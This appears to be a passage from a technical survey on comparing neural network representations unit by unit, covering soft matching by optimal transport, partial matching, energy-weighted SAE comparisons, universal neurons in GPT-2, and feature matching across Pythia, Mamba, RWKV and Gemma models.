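Dividing the total by six, the width of the larger layer, would lower this score to 0.5. But it would also give a score of only 0.5 for X and a layer W that contains every unit of X twice, even though X and W have the same kinds of unit in the same proportions. Soft matching handles both cases.

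| Rule | X and Y | X to Z | Z to X | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One-to-one, averaged over the pairs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-to-one, divided by the larger width | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft matching | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Dividing each unit's weight

Soft matching gives each layer a total weight of 1 and shares it equally among the layer's units. A matching is then a table $P$, where $p_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that unit $i$ of A places on unit $j$ of B. The score is

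$$\max_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\,s_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j p_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_A},\qquad \sum_i p_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_B}.$$

The first constraint requires all of the weight of each unit in A to be assigned to units in B, and the second limits the total weight assigned to each unit in B. This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move goods as cheaply as possible. Khosla and Williams compare A's units to warehouses that each hold $1/N_A$ of the stock, and B's units to warehouses that each need $1/N_B$ of it.

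In the example, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 has to go to units copied from Y, where the similarity is 0, so only half of the weight scores 1. In W, each unit of X has two copies that take 1/6 each, so all of the weight scores 1.

If B is exactly $k$ times as wide as A, soft matching is equivalent to replacing every unit of A with $k$ copies and then running a one-to-one assignment. For other widths, the weight of some units must be split across several partners. Even then, at least one optimal plan uses at most $N_A+N_B-1$ pairs, so most entries of $P$ are zero.

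When two layers have the same number of units, soft matching can reach its best score without splitting any unit's weight. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit's weight is split equally between its two possible partners. This plan is the average of the two possible one-to-one pairings, so its score is the average of their scores, and the better pairing scores at least as high. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every permitted plan is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings, so the same argument holds for any number of units. The soft matching score between layers of equal size is therefore the mean score of the Hungarian assignment. Soft matching still pairs the sixth face filter from the AlexNet discussion with a leftover partner.

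Swapping the layers only transposes $P$, so the score stays the same. The score also can't exceed the lower of the two best-match scores, because a unit contributes the most when all of its weight is on its best match.

Khosla and Williams also define a distance,

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are response profiles. For profiles of length one, $\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2=2-2s_{ij}$, so the same plan solves both problems. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. To see why, take the best plan from A to B and pass the weight that reaches each unit of B on to C, in the proportions of the best plan from B to C. The result is a permitted plan from A to C whose cost is at most that of the two legs together, and the best plan costs no more.

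In the example, Z is at distance 1 from both X and Y, so the triangle inequality allows X and Y to be at most 2 apart, and they are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. Taking the best match for each unit in the narrower layer would put Z at distance 0 from both, and the triangle inequality would then require the distance between X and Y to be 0.

### Rotating the axes

Soft matching needs its own chance level. Khosla and Williams got one by rotating the activations of one network, in an experiment with small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and applied it in steps $Q^\alpha$, from no rotation at $\alpha=0$ to the full rotation at $\alpha=1$, recomputing the plan and its score at each step.

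The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for two ResNet20 networks with different starting weights, for networks trained on the two different image sets, and between ResNet20 and VGG16, whose layers differ in width, so a strict one-to-one distance would not apply.

The score at full rotation is the chance level. The rotated layer has the same number of units, receives the same images, and keeps all the distances between their representations. Rotation should therefore preserve any part of the score that comes from width, shared inputs or overall geometry, and the matching is just as free to select good pairs. Rotation does remove any special role for the original units. The intermediate steps also check that the original axes score higher than slightly rotated ones, at least along the path that the researchers tried.

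This chance level can be high when the activations vary mostly along one direction that both networks share. Nearly every random mixture of units then picks up some of that shared variation, so mixtures from the two networks correlate. This may be why some rotated layers of ResNet18 and VGG19, described earlier, still had average correlations above 0.5.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, instead deal with selection through five-fold cross-validation, fitting the plan on four fifths of the images and scoring it on the rest. Pairs that matched only because of noise then score about zero on average. But pairs that correlate because both units respond to bright images keep their score, so cross-validation doesn't replace the rotation test.

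The same study compared 35 image models and tested how well each similarity measure separates families of models with the same design and training method. It measured separation as $d'$, the gap between average similarities within and between families, divided by their typical standard deviation. Soft matching scored 3.59, compared with 3.91 for linear CKA, which ignores individual units, and 3.95 for a related measure based on distances between images. Soft matching clearly picks up real differences between models, but pairing units gave no advantage on this task.

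Pairing units helped when Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with activity in three visual pathways of the human brain. Linear regression gave similar rankings for all three pathways, whereas soft matching favoured the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with recognising objects.

### When one feature becomes several

Researchers choose the dictionary size of an SAE, so comparisons between SAEs of different sizes are common. A broad feature in a small SAE often splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In the discussion of their earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask mention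 a weekday feature in an SAE with 768 features that splits into features for single days in an SAE with 49,152.

One-to-one matching would pair the weekday feature with the feature for one day and leave the features for the other days unmatched. It could match at most 1.6% of the larger SAE's features, even if all of them were narrower versions of features in the smaller SAE.

To tell such features from new ones, Leask and colleagues find the best match in the smaller SAE for each feature of the larger one, using the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. For GPT-2, they call a feature "novel" if its best match has a cosine similarity below 0.7. They then test the label by adding the feature to the smaller SAE. A new feature should reduce the reconstruction error, while one that the smaller SAE already covers should increase it, because the reconstruction then counts the same thing twice.

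Bussmann and Leask give the counts for SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features:

| Best-match cosine | Features of the larger SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The best-match rate is therefore 57%, or 879 of 1,536 features. (The post's summary gives about 65%, which doesn't agree with these counts.) An exclusive rule can match at most 768 of the 1,536 features, or 50%, because the smaller SAE has only 768 features. At least 111 of the 879 features would therefore go unmatched.

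Most of the 879 units are not new, since adding them increased the reconstruction error in 68% of cases, compared with 4% for the novel group. Best match still somewhat overstates how many units match, because the other 281 did improve the reconstruction.

Best match can also err the other way. Bussmann and Leask observe that the weekday feature lies close to the mean of the single-day features. If $k$ vectors of length one all have cosine $c$ with one another, each has a cosine of

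$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

with their mean. Seven days would need cosines of at least 0.41 with one another to reach 0.7. If they were less alike, all seven would count as novel, even though together they make up the old feature. For SAEs of another model, Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4, so the value of 0.7 does not carry over from one model to the next.

A larger SAE can also combine features that a smaller one represents separately. Leask and colleagues describe a small SAE with three colour features and three shape features, and a larger one with nine features for combinations such as "blue square". If the six original directions are at right angles and each combination weights its colour and shape equally, "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". Best match pairs each of the nine combinations with a feature in the small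 SAE at 0.707. One-to-one assignment pairs only six, because the small SAE has only six features, so the other three combinations look new.

Soft matching uses all nine combinations. Each has a weight of 1/9 and can place half of it on its colour and half on its shape. Every colour then receives three portions of 1/18, which add up to its own weight of 1/6. No weight goes to unrelated features, and the score is 0.707.

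### Dividing weight without combining units

The small SAE can express a blue square exactly, as blue plus square, but soft matching still gives a similarity of 0.707. This is because soft matching divides a unit's weight among several partners and averages the separate similarities, without comparing the unit with the sum of its partners.

Wu and colleagues use a variant of soft matching that correlates each unit of one model with the weighted sum of its partners in the other. For the colour and shape vectors, this gives "blue square" a score of 1. But the variant is no longer symmetric. The sum of the three blue combinations also contains a circle, a square and a triangle, so its cosine with "blue" is only 0.87. Two papers that report a soft-matching score may therefore have measured different things.

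The same limit explains how superposition lowers these scores. Longon and colleagues write the activations of two layers as $Y_a=ZA_a$ and $Y_b=ZA_b$, where $Z$ holds the features that both layers represent and the columns of $A_a$ and $A_b$ say how each unit mixes them. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, and each unit's mixing weights have length one, the similarity matrix is

$$G=A_a^\top A_b .$$

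Each entry of $G$ compares how one unit from each layer mixes the features. The scores for best match, one-to-one assignment and soft matching are all computed from $G$, so none of them can reach 1 unless the units mix the features in the same way.

Longon and colleagues show that the loss is fully recoverable in theory. If few features are active at once and the mixing is well behaved enough, an ideal sparse method recovers the same features from both layers, and the assignment score becomes 1. Trained SAEs come close to this only in the easiest of the toy networks described earlier, which has 32 units for 64 features.

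In real image classifiers, SAE features raised the soft-matching score in deep layers. In intermediate layers, they raised it by less in a vision transformer and lowered it in ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate features are simpler and already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors lower the score more than disentangling raises it. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true features of ResNet50, and the score would also fall if the two SAEs learned different features.

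Unlike soft matching, linear regression can combine units by itself. One network's SAE features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. However, replacing neurons with SAE features in both networks made the regression score worse in every case except the largest toy network. The same replacement often improved the soft matching score, which fits the idea that mixed units harm soft matching more than regression.

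### Should every unit count equally?

Soft matching treats every unit in a layer as equally important. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), which extends the method from single layers to whole networks, makes this explicit by giving each of a layer's $N$ neurons a weight of $1/N$.

Giving every unit equal weight in the matching can change a score when nothing of substance has changed. If we duplicate one of the three units of X and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, the network computes the same function. But the duplicated unit now holds 2/4 of the matching weight instead of 1/3, so the soft-matching score between the old and new layers is 5/6, or 0.83, while best match gives 1 in both directions.

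One reply is that the duplicate is a real difference when the question is how networks distribute their units. Equal weights also require no further measurements or choices. This defence is weaker for SAEs, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size and splitting can affect many features at once.

Another reply is to measure how much each unit matters. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each SAE feature by its energy, the mean square of its activation $h_j$:

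$$a_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^2]} .$$

With $b_k$ as the weights in the other SAE, the rows of the plan must add up to $a_j$ and the columns to $b_k$. The cost of a pair is

$$c_{jk}=2\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}\right),$$

which is 0 for features that always activate in proportion and 2 for features that never activate together. The method also adds a penalty, with strength $\varepsilon$, that spreads the weight more evenly. This makes the plan unique and allows the researchers to compute confidence intervals, but it also means that an SAE compared with itself has a cost above zero.

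Energy weights suit feature splitting. Suppose a feature in one SAE splits into several in the other, each active on a different part of the original's inputs. Their energies add up to the original's, so its weight divides among them exactly, in proportion to their energies. With equal weights and SAEs of the same width, three such features would have three times the original's weight, and two thirds of their combined weight would have to be matched to unrelated features.

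A narrower feature with a third of the original's energy has an activation cosine of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with it, so the split still has a matching cost of 0.85, even though nothing is missing. In this model all the features share one decoder vector, so comparing decoder vectors would give a cost of zero.

Suvorikova and her co-authors also model absorption. Suppose one SAE has a feature for animals and another for dogs, and both activate on text about dogs. In the second SAE, only the dog feature activates on such text, and it represents both concepts. If a share $\varphi$ of the original animal feature's energy came from dogs, the best plan places $1-\varphi$ of that feature's weight on the new animal feature and $\varphi$ on the new dog feature. Best match would record only one of these links. The result holds as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero and for these four features alone. In a full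 dictionary, other features can also receive some of the weight.

Energy doesn't solve the duplication problem in general. If an SAE replaces one feature with two identical ones at half strength, each has a quarter of the original energy, so together they have half, although the output is unchanged. When a feature is split into narrower ones, their energies sum to the original energy only if the narrower features never activate together or their decoder vectors are at right angles.

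In the main experiment, the researchers trained five SAEs with 64 features each on TinyStories-1M, a language model trained on children's stories. They compared every pair of SAEs on stories about animals and on stories about family. The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family, which correspond to average cosines of 0.49 and 0.47. The difference in cost is small, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.023 to 0.030, excludes zero.

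Whether this difference is detectable depends on the rule. The $z$-statistic, which divides a difference by its standard error, was 15.0 with energy weights and 1.5 with equal weights. It was 1.1 for the Hungarian algorithm, which at equal widths is the equal-weight rule without the penalty, and 6.9 for a measure based on nearest neighbours. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that these values do not compare the rules' statistical power, because the rules measure different things. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the weights, which equal-weight rules cannot detect.

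The plan can match features partially, as it does with a pair for words such as "mom" and "dad". On the family stories, it assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this filled only 54.76% of the second's weight. Both percentages describe the same link, and they differ because the second feature has about 1.8 times the energy of the first.

The clear difference between topics did not appear in three larger models, where the confidence intervals from ten SAEs per model all included zero. The relationship between energy and cost was more consistent. The most energetic features, which together held half of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29% of the cost, while the least energetic, with a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. Features with little energy therefore match much worse, and an energy-weighted score partly hides this.

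All of these comparisons are between SAEs of equal width. The splitting model gives a good reason to use energy weights when comparing a small dictionary with a large one, but the experiments did not test that case.

### Leaving some weight unmatched

Soft matching still forces every unit to place all of its weight. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, drop this requirement. Units may place up to $1/N_A$ and receive up to $1/N_B$, and only a chosen share $s$ of the total weight has to find a partner:

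$$\sum_j p_{ij}\le\frac1{N_A},\qquad \sum_i p_{ij}\le\frac1{N_B},\qquad \sum_{i,j}p_{ij}=s .$$

One simulation compares a reference layer of 100 units with two candidates. The first contains counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise. The second has 100 units, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching scores the first at 0.339 and the second at 0.415, so it ranks the layer with fewer shared units higher. Partial matching reverses the order, scoring the first at 0.715 and the second at 0.645.

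Width explains most of the first result. In the 160-unit layer, the 100 real counterparts hold 62.5% of the weight, while in the other layer the 80 counterparts hold 80%. Dividing the ordinary scores by these shares gives 0.54 and 0.52, so the real pairs match about equally well in both layers. Whether the 160-unit layer should score higher depends on its 60 extra units. They should not lower its score if they are noise from a faulty recording, but they might if they are features that the reference layer lacks.

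The partial scores are averages over the matched weight only, since a score of 0.715 would otherwise be impossible. Reducing $s$ never lowers such an average, because the method can drop the worst pairs first. A partial score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $s$, just as the mean over mutual nearest neighbours is hard to interpret without the number of pairs.

Kapoor and colleagues choose $s$ by plotting the total cost against the unmatched share and looking for the sharpest bend. In a simulation with 100 real pairs among 120 and 190 units, the bend was at 90/190, or 0.47. The 100 pairs together could have carried 100/190, or 0.53, so the method excluded the noise but also about a tenth of the real matches.

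Brain recordings provide a test with a known answer. The researchers pooled small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, from two visual areas, matched them between two people, and measured the share of matched voxels that came from corresponding areas. For one pair of areas, this share rose from 83.3% to 97.1%, but only 42% of the voxels contributed. In ten of the fifteen pairs, the improvement was at most one percentage point, and the method kept at least 95% of the voxels. According to the paper, a bend near either end of the curve often means there is no clear bend to find.

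Partial matching also ranks units by how well they match. In two ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights, the artificial images that most excited the best-matched units were nearly identical, while those for the worst-matched units differed. Randomly rotating one network lowered the score at every value of $s$, so the agreement among the best-matched units also depends on the original axes.

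Partial matching, however, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, as the X, Y and Z example shows. At $s=0.5$, each unit of X places half of its weight on its copy in Z and leaves the rest unmatched, for an average similarity of 1. Y also matches Z perfectly, while X and Y still score 0. Soft matching was designed to prevent this result, and readers can tell only from the reported value of $s$ that X and Y each lack half of Z's units.

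## Neurons and features across different language models

Studies that compare language models mostly use best match. The models have tens of thousands of neurons, or hundreds of thousands of SAE features, so an exact assignment takes a lot of compute. Researchers also usually want to know whether a given unit exists in another model, and best match suits that question.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

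In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model and correlated every neuron in the first with every neuron in the other four, regardless of layer. For each neuron in the first model, they then took the best match in each of the other four.

From each best match they subtracted a baseline. To get it, they multiplied the activations of every layer in the other model by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and searched the resulting mixtures for the best match. If $\rho$ is a correlation with an ordinary neuron and $\bar\rho$ a correlation with a mixture, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

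$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the four other models. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

The baseline repeats the search for a maximum, as a fair null should. Sampling noise has little effect, since the best of 98,304 noise correlations over 100 million independent tokens would be about 0.0005. The baseline mainly removes the correlation that a neuron has with almost any mixture simply because both models read the same text. It also makes the threshold strict. A neuron with a baseline of 0.3 needs an average best match above 0.8 to qualify, and one with a baseline of 0.5 or more cannot qualify.

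In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pythia-160M is closer in size to GPT-2 small but has about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium.

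Universal neurons activate rarely but strongly, and most respond to something easy to describe, such as a particular word or the start of a text. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responds to the letter and to tokens that begin with it.

The formula for excess correlation doesn't account for several neurons matching the same partner, so near-copies that share one partner can all count as universal. The researchers found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If another model had only 50 of these, one-to-one matching would leave 55 without a good partner, about 4% of the universal neurons. Duplicates may also help explain the high share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small, whose neurons have more similar weights than those of the other models. Counting the distinct partners of the universal neurons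 would show how much this matters.

This problem does not undermine the main finding that few neurons are universal, because if the baseline stays the same, requiring one-to-one matches can lower the shares of neurons counted as universal but not raise them.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. More than 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions. So universal neurons seem to be stable neurons that contribute to the models' predictions, not neurons that crossed a threshold by chance.

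### Sparse features in Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied best match to Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries a running state from token to token. Because Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's neurons, they trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature from any layer, measured over a million tokens.

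| What they matched | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia features to Mamba features | 0.681 |
| Pythia features to features of a second Pythia, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia features to features of a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Pythia features to a random SAE | below 0.196 |
| Pythia neurons to Mamba activations | 0.291 |
| Pythia neurons, random baseline | 0.078 |

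The random SAE had as many features as the Mamba SAE and was equally sparse, and Wang and colleagues searched it for the maximum in the same way. Picking the best of many candidates therefore can't explain the 0.681. The comparisons between seeds give a realistic upper limit, since even SAEs for the same model don't match fully. The average is only 0.044 lower for Mamba than for a second Pythia. For more than 60% of the Pythia features, the best correlations in Mamba and in the second Pythia differed by less than 0.05.

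A moderate correlation doesn't always mean that a counterpart is missing, because two features for the same abstract theme may activate on the same texts but with different strengths. The features that GPT-4o rated as simplest, which respond to a single token, tended to match best. Features whose best correlation was below about 0.2, close to the random level, mostly had no clear meaning.

Wang and colleagues also ran the matching in reverse and added a third design, RWKV, which combines elements of transformers and recurrent networks.

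| Models | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Pythia and RWKV | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| RWKV and Mamba | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Pythia and second Pythia | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The average depends more on which model the features come from than on which model is searched for matches. Mamba's features average 0.74 and 0.71, Pythia's 0.68 and 0.61, and RWKV's 0.55 and 0.49. The researchers attribute Mamba's higher averages to its having more layers that contain simple features, which match well in any model. The number of candidates can't explain the difference, because Mamba's features have only half as many candidates in Pythia as Pythia's have in Mamba.

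The choice between best match and an exclusive rule could matter a lot here. Each layer of these models adds to a running total, so a feature often persists from one layer to the next, and SAEs at neighbouring layers probably learn many of the same features. Best match allows all of these copies to share a partner. An exclusive rule could pair at most half of Mamba's features, because Pythia has only half as many. If unpaired features counted as zero, the average score from Mamba to Pythia could not exceed 0.5.

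### Removing the pairs that share a partner

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that have the same arrangement in two models, even if the individual features differ. They first used best match to pair each SAE feature of the smaller model with its most correlated feature in the larger one. They then removed pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or other tokens without a clear concept, and finally many-to-one pairs, in which several features share a partner.

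Unlike the one-to-one rules described so far, this one leaves a feature unmatched if it loses its partner, so it produces a smaller set of pairs instead of a complete assignment. Lan and colleagues chose this rule because they did not expect every feature to have a counterpart, and forcing a pair would add noise.

Their counts show how common collisions are. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs that would survive if each feature left after the token filter had a random partner. This share is about $e^{-f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of features left after the filter.

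| Layers | Pairs after token filter | After removing many-to-one pairs | Share left | Share left with random partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M layer 2, Pythia-160M layer 3 | 7,788 | 3,152 | 40% | 79% |
| Pythia-70M layer 3, Pythia-160M layer 5 | 8,170 | 4,796 | 59% | 78% |
| Pythia-70M layer 5, Pythia-160M layer 1 | 19,549 | 3,115 | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14 | 4,214 | 3,553 | 84% | 77% |

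The Pythia models have far more collisions than random choice would produce. Some features of the larger model may be hubs, or the smaller model may have many near-identical features. The small sample may also explain the collisions. The researchers used only 30,000 tokens for SAEs with 32,768 features, and a feature that never activates on those tokens can't be the best match for any other feature. Random choice among about 8,600 active features would be enough to produce the 40% in the first row.

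### Why one-to-one pairs can score higher

Lan and colleagues did not use the average correlation of the pairs as their main result. They scored the pairs with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which measures how similar two whole spaces are. In their version, the paired features' decoder vectors form the rows of two matrices, $X$ for one model and $Y$ for the other, so that row $k$ of $Y$ is the partner of row $k$ of $X$. The method first keeps only the directions in which each set of vectors varies most. It then looks for weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise

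$$\mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb),$$

finds further pairs of directions in the same way, and averages their correlations. The score is 1 if a linear transformation turns one set of vectors into the other, so it doesn't matter that the two models use unrelated coordinates. It does matter which rows are paired.

They also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distances between all the features within each model and checks whether the two sets of distances rank in a similar order.

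Removing many-to-one pairs slightly raised the SVCCA score for most pairs of layers and lowered it for a few. But for layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.35. The researchers also briefly tried greedy one-to-one matching, which seemed to work well.

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) adopted that greedy rule and compared it with best match on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two language models of the same family. They call the result a bijective matching, but it is not the optimal assignment that the Hungarian algorithm would find.

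| Score | Greedy one-to-one | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| Highest SVCCA | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| SVCCA in the middle layers | 0.64–0.71 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Highest RSA | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Both rules gave their highest SVCCA score for layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. The scores are averages over five runs, except those for the middle layers under best match, which come from a single run. Son and colleagues report a variance of less than 0.02 between runs under best match. They presumably mean the spread of the scores, because a true variance of 0.02 would mean a standard deviation of 0.14, much more than the gap between the two rules' scores.

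Best match has the highest average pair correlation by definition, but it scores lower here. The matching rules are based on activations, while SVCCA and RSA compare decoder vectors, so the pairs with the highest activation correlations do not necessarily give the most similar spaces.

The order can reverse, as in a small example where each feature has a single decoder coordinate, equal to 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A1 to A4 and the same for B1 to B4. The activations of A1 and B1 correlate at 0.90, as do those of A3 and B3. A2 correlates at 0.80 with B1 and 0.78 with B2, while A4 correlates at 0.80 with B3 and 0.78 with B4. All other correlations are low.

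Best match pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 and A4 with B3, for an average activation correlation of 0.85. Greedy one-to-one matching pairs each A feature with the B feature of the same number and averages 0.84. But the decoder coordinates of the one-to-one pairs correlate perfectly, while best match pairs the coordinates 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 1, 3, 3, which correlate at 0.89. A1 and A2 have different coordinates, and pairing both with B1 loses that difference.

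Exclusive pairing doesn't always help, however. Suppose that only a share $p$ of A's features have real counterparts, and that these pairs correlate at $r$ along some direction. The effect of the other features depends on what the rule does with them:

| Treatment of features without a counterpart | Correlation over all remaining pairs |
|---|---|
| Remove them | $r$ |
| Give them all the same partner, at the average position | $\sqrt{p}\,r$ |
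| Give each its own unrelated partner | $p\,r$ |

Forcing every feature into an exclusive pair can lower the score more than letting features share partners, because unrelated partners add variation to $Y$ that has nothing to do with $X$, while a shared partner adds no variation. The higher one-to-one score on Gemma suggests that many second-choice partners were good matches, as in the example, or that the token filter, which Son and colleagues also used, removed many of the bad ones.

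In this simple model, a drop from 0.73 to 0.69 requires only about 11% of the features to share a single uninformative partner. The model can't explain the jump from 0.03 to 0.35 in Pythia, because 40% of those pairs did not share a partner, and it therefore predicts a score of at least 0.22 before the pairs that did are removed. Lan and colleagues call this layer pair an anomaly, and in a later run with more tokens they suggest matching errors as a possible cause. A single partner repeated thousands of times could also dominate the directions that SVCCA keeps.

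### Randomly paired features as a baseline

Both studies compare their SVCCA scores with scores for randomly paired features. In Son and colleagues' experiments, random pairs scored 0.005 to 0.034, so even the weakest real alignment, at about 0.30, looks far above chance. Lan and colleagues found a similar gap for two layers of the same Gemma models, with 0.70 for the selected pairs and 0.009 for random ones.

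Pairs chosen for their activations have much more similar decoder geometry than random pairs, which shows that the selection worked. But the random pairs went through no selection, so the baseline is not the chance level of either matching rule. A proper null would require shuffling the texts for one model, then repeating the pairing and the token filters before computing SVCCA.

That null might also turn out low. The method chooses pairs by their activations but scores them by their decoder vectors, so an accidental correlation in the activations need not raise the score. It would directly inflate a mean activation correlation, because the same numbers would be used to choose the pairs and to score them. Random pairing is therefore a less serious flaw here, but how much less would have to be measured.

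The SVCCA score expected by chance also depends on the number of pairs. When Lan and colleagues matched features for particular concepts, randomly shuffled pairs scored 0.05 with 228 features about time but 0.15 with 24 features about emotions. Removing many-to-one pairs leaves fewer pairs, which can change the score even when the pairs are random, so each matching rule needs its own baseline.

Lan and colleagues ran one control that includes the selection. They trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer, and matched them to SAEs for the trained model. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1% of the pairs survived the filters. This is better evidence that the similarity depends on what the models learned, but it is not overwhelming, because these SAEs were trained on much less text than the public ones. When both models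 were trained but their SAEs were of this lower quality, usually only 2% to 4% of the pairs survived, compared with 20% to 30% for the public SAEs.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) builds one-to-one pairing into a test of whether the sparse features of two models are independent. With $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ as the feature activations, its score is

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \frac{\langle Z_1,\,Z_2\Pi\rangle}{\lVert Z_1\rVert\,\lVert Z_2\rVert},$$

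where $\Pi$ ranges over all reorderings of the features. This is an assignment problem, but on raw dot products instead of correlations, so features with large activations count for more. A fair null for this test also has to repeat the search over reorderings.

### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but features with the same index correspond across all four models. The models split text into different tokens, so the method first finds stretches of text that end at a token boundary in all four. The shared dictionary retains 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explain.

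For comparison, the researchers trained separate SAEs and paired their features by best match. Corresponding features in the shared dictionary had correlations 1.8 times as high as those pairs. Best match is the right choice here because it favours the separate SAEs, so a one-to-one assignment could only widen the gap.

The shared dictionary also has an advantage because its features are trained to reconstruct the other models' activations. Selecting features jointly across models can further inflate the correlations because, as Ognev and colleagues point out, it makes features activate together by construction. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when features were selected jointly across all four models, but lower correlations when they were selected separately for each model.

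## Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model from different random seeds give a simple test of the pairing rules, because they have the same number of features and their decoder vectors can be compared directly. Researchers have applied both best match and one-to-one assignment to such SAEs, and the two rules gave almost the same match rates.

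### Averaging the highest cosines

Early comparisons mostly used the mean max cosine similarity, which averages each feature's cosine similarity with its best match in the other dictionary. According to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), the measure dates from 2022 and originally compared a learned dictionary with the true one. Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so researchers substitute another learned dictionary, such as a larger SAE or one trained from a different seed.

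This measure can count one feature several times. If four near-copies in one SAE all match a single feature in the other, as in the earlier example, each high score is correct, but their average overstates how similar the two dictionaries are.

### Shared features in Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input. All of them processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

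The strict test counts a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in the encoder and decoder assignments, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. By this test, two of the Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their features, and the Llama 3 8B SAEs, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reported 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same Pythia layer. The paper does not explain why the Pythia figure changed.

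The cosines fall into a high group and a low group. Pairs on which the two assignments agree have an average cosine of 0.72, and the other pairs average 0.33. Descriptions of the features written by a language model fit this split. In a pair with a cosine of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs such as "often". In a pair with a cosine of 0.10, one feature responds to country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and the other to single characters inside longer words.

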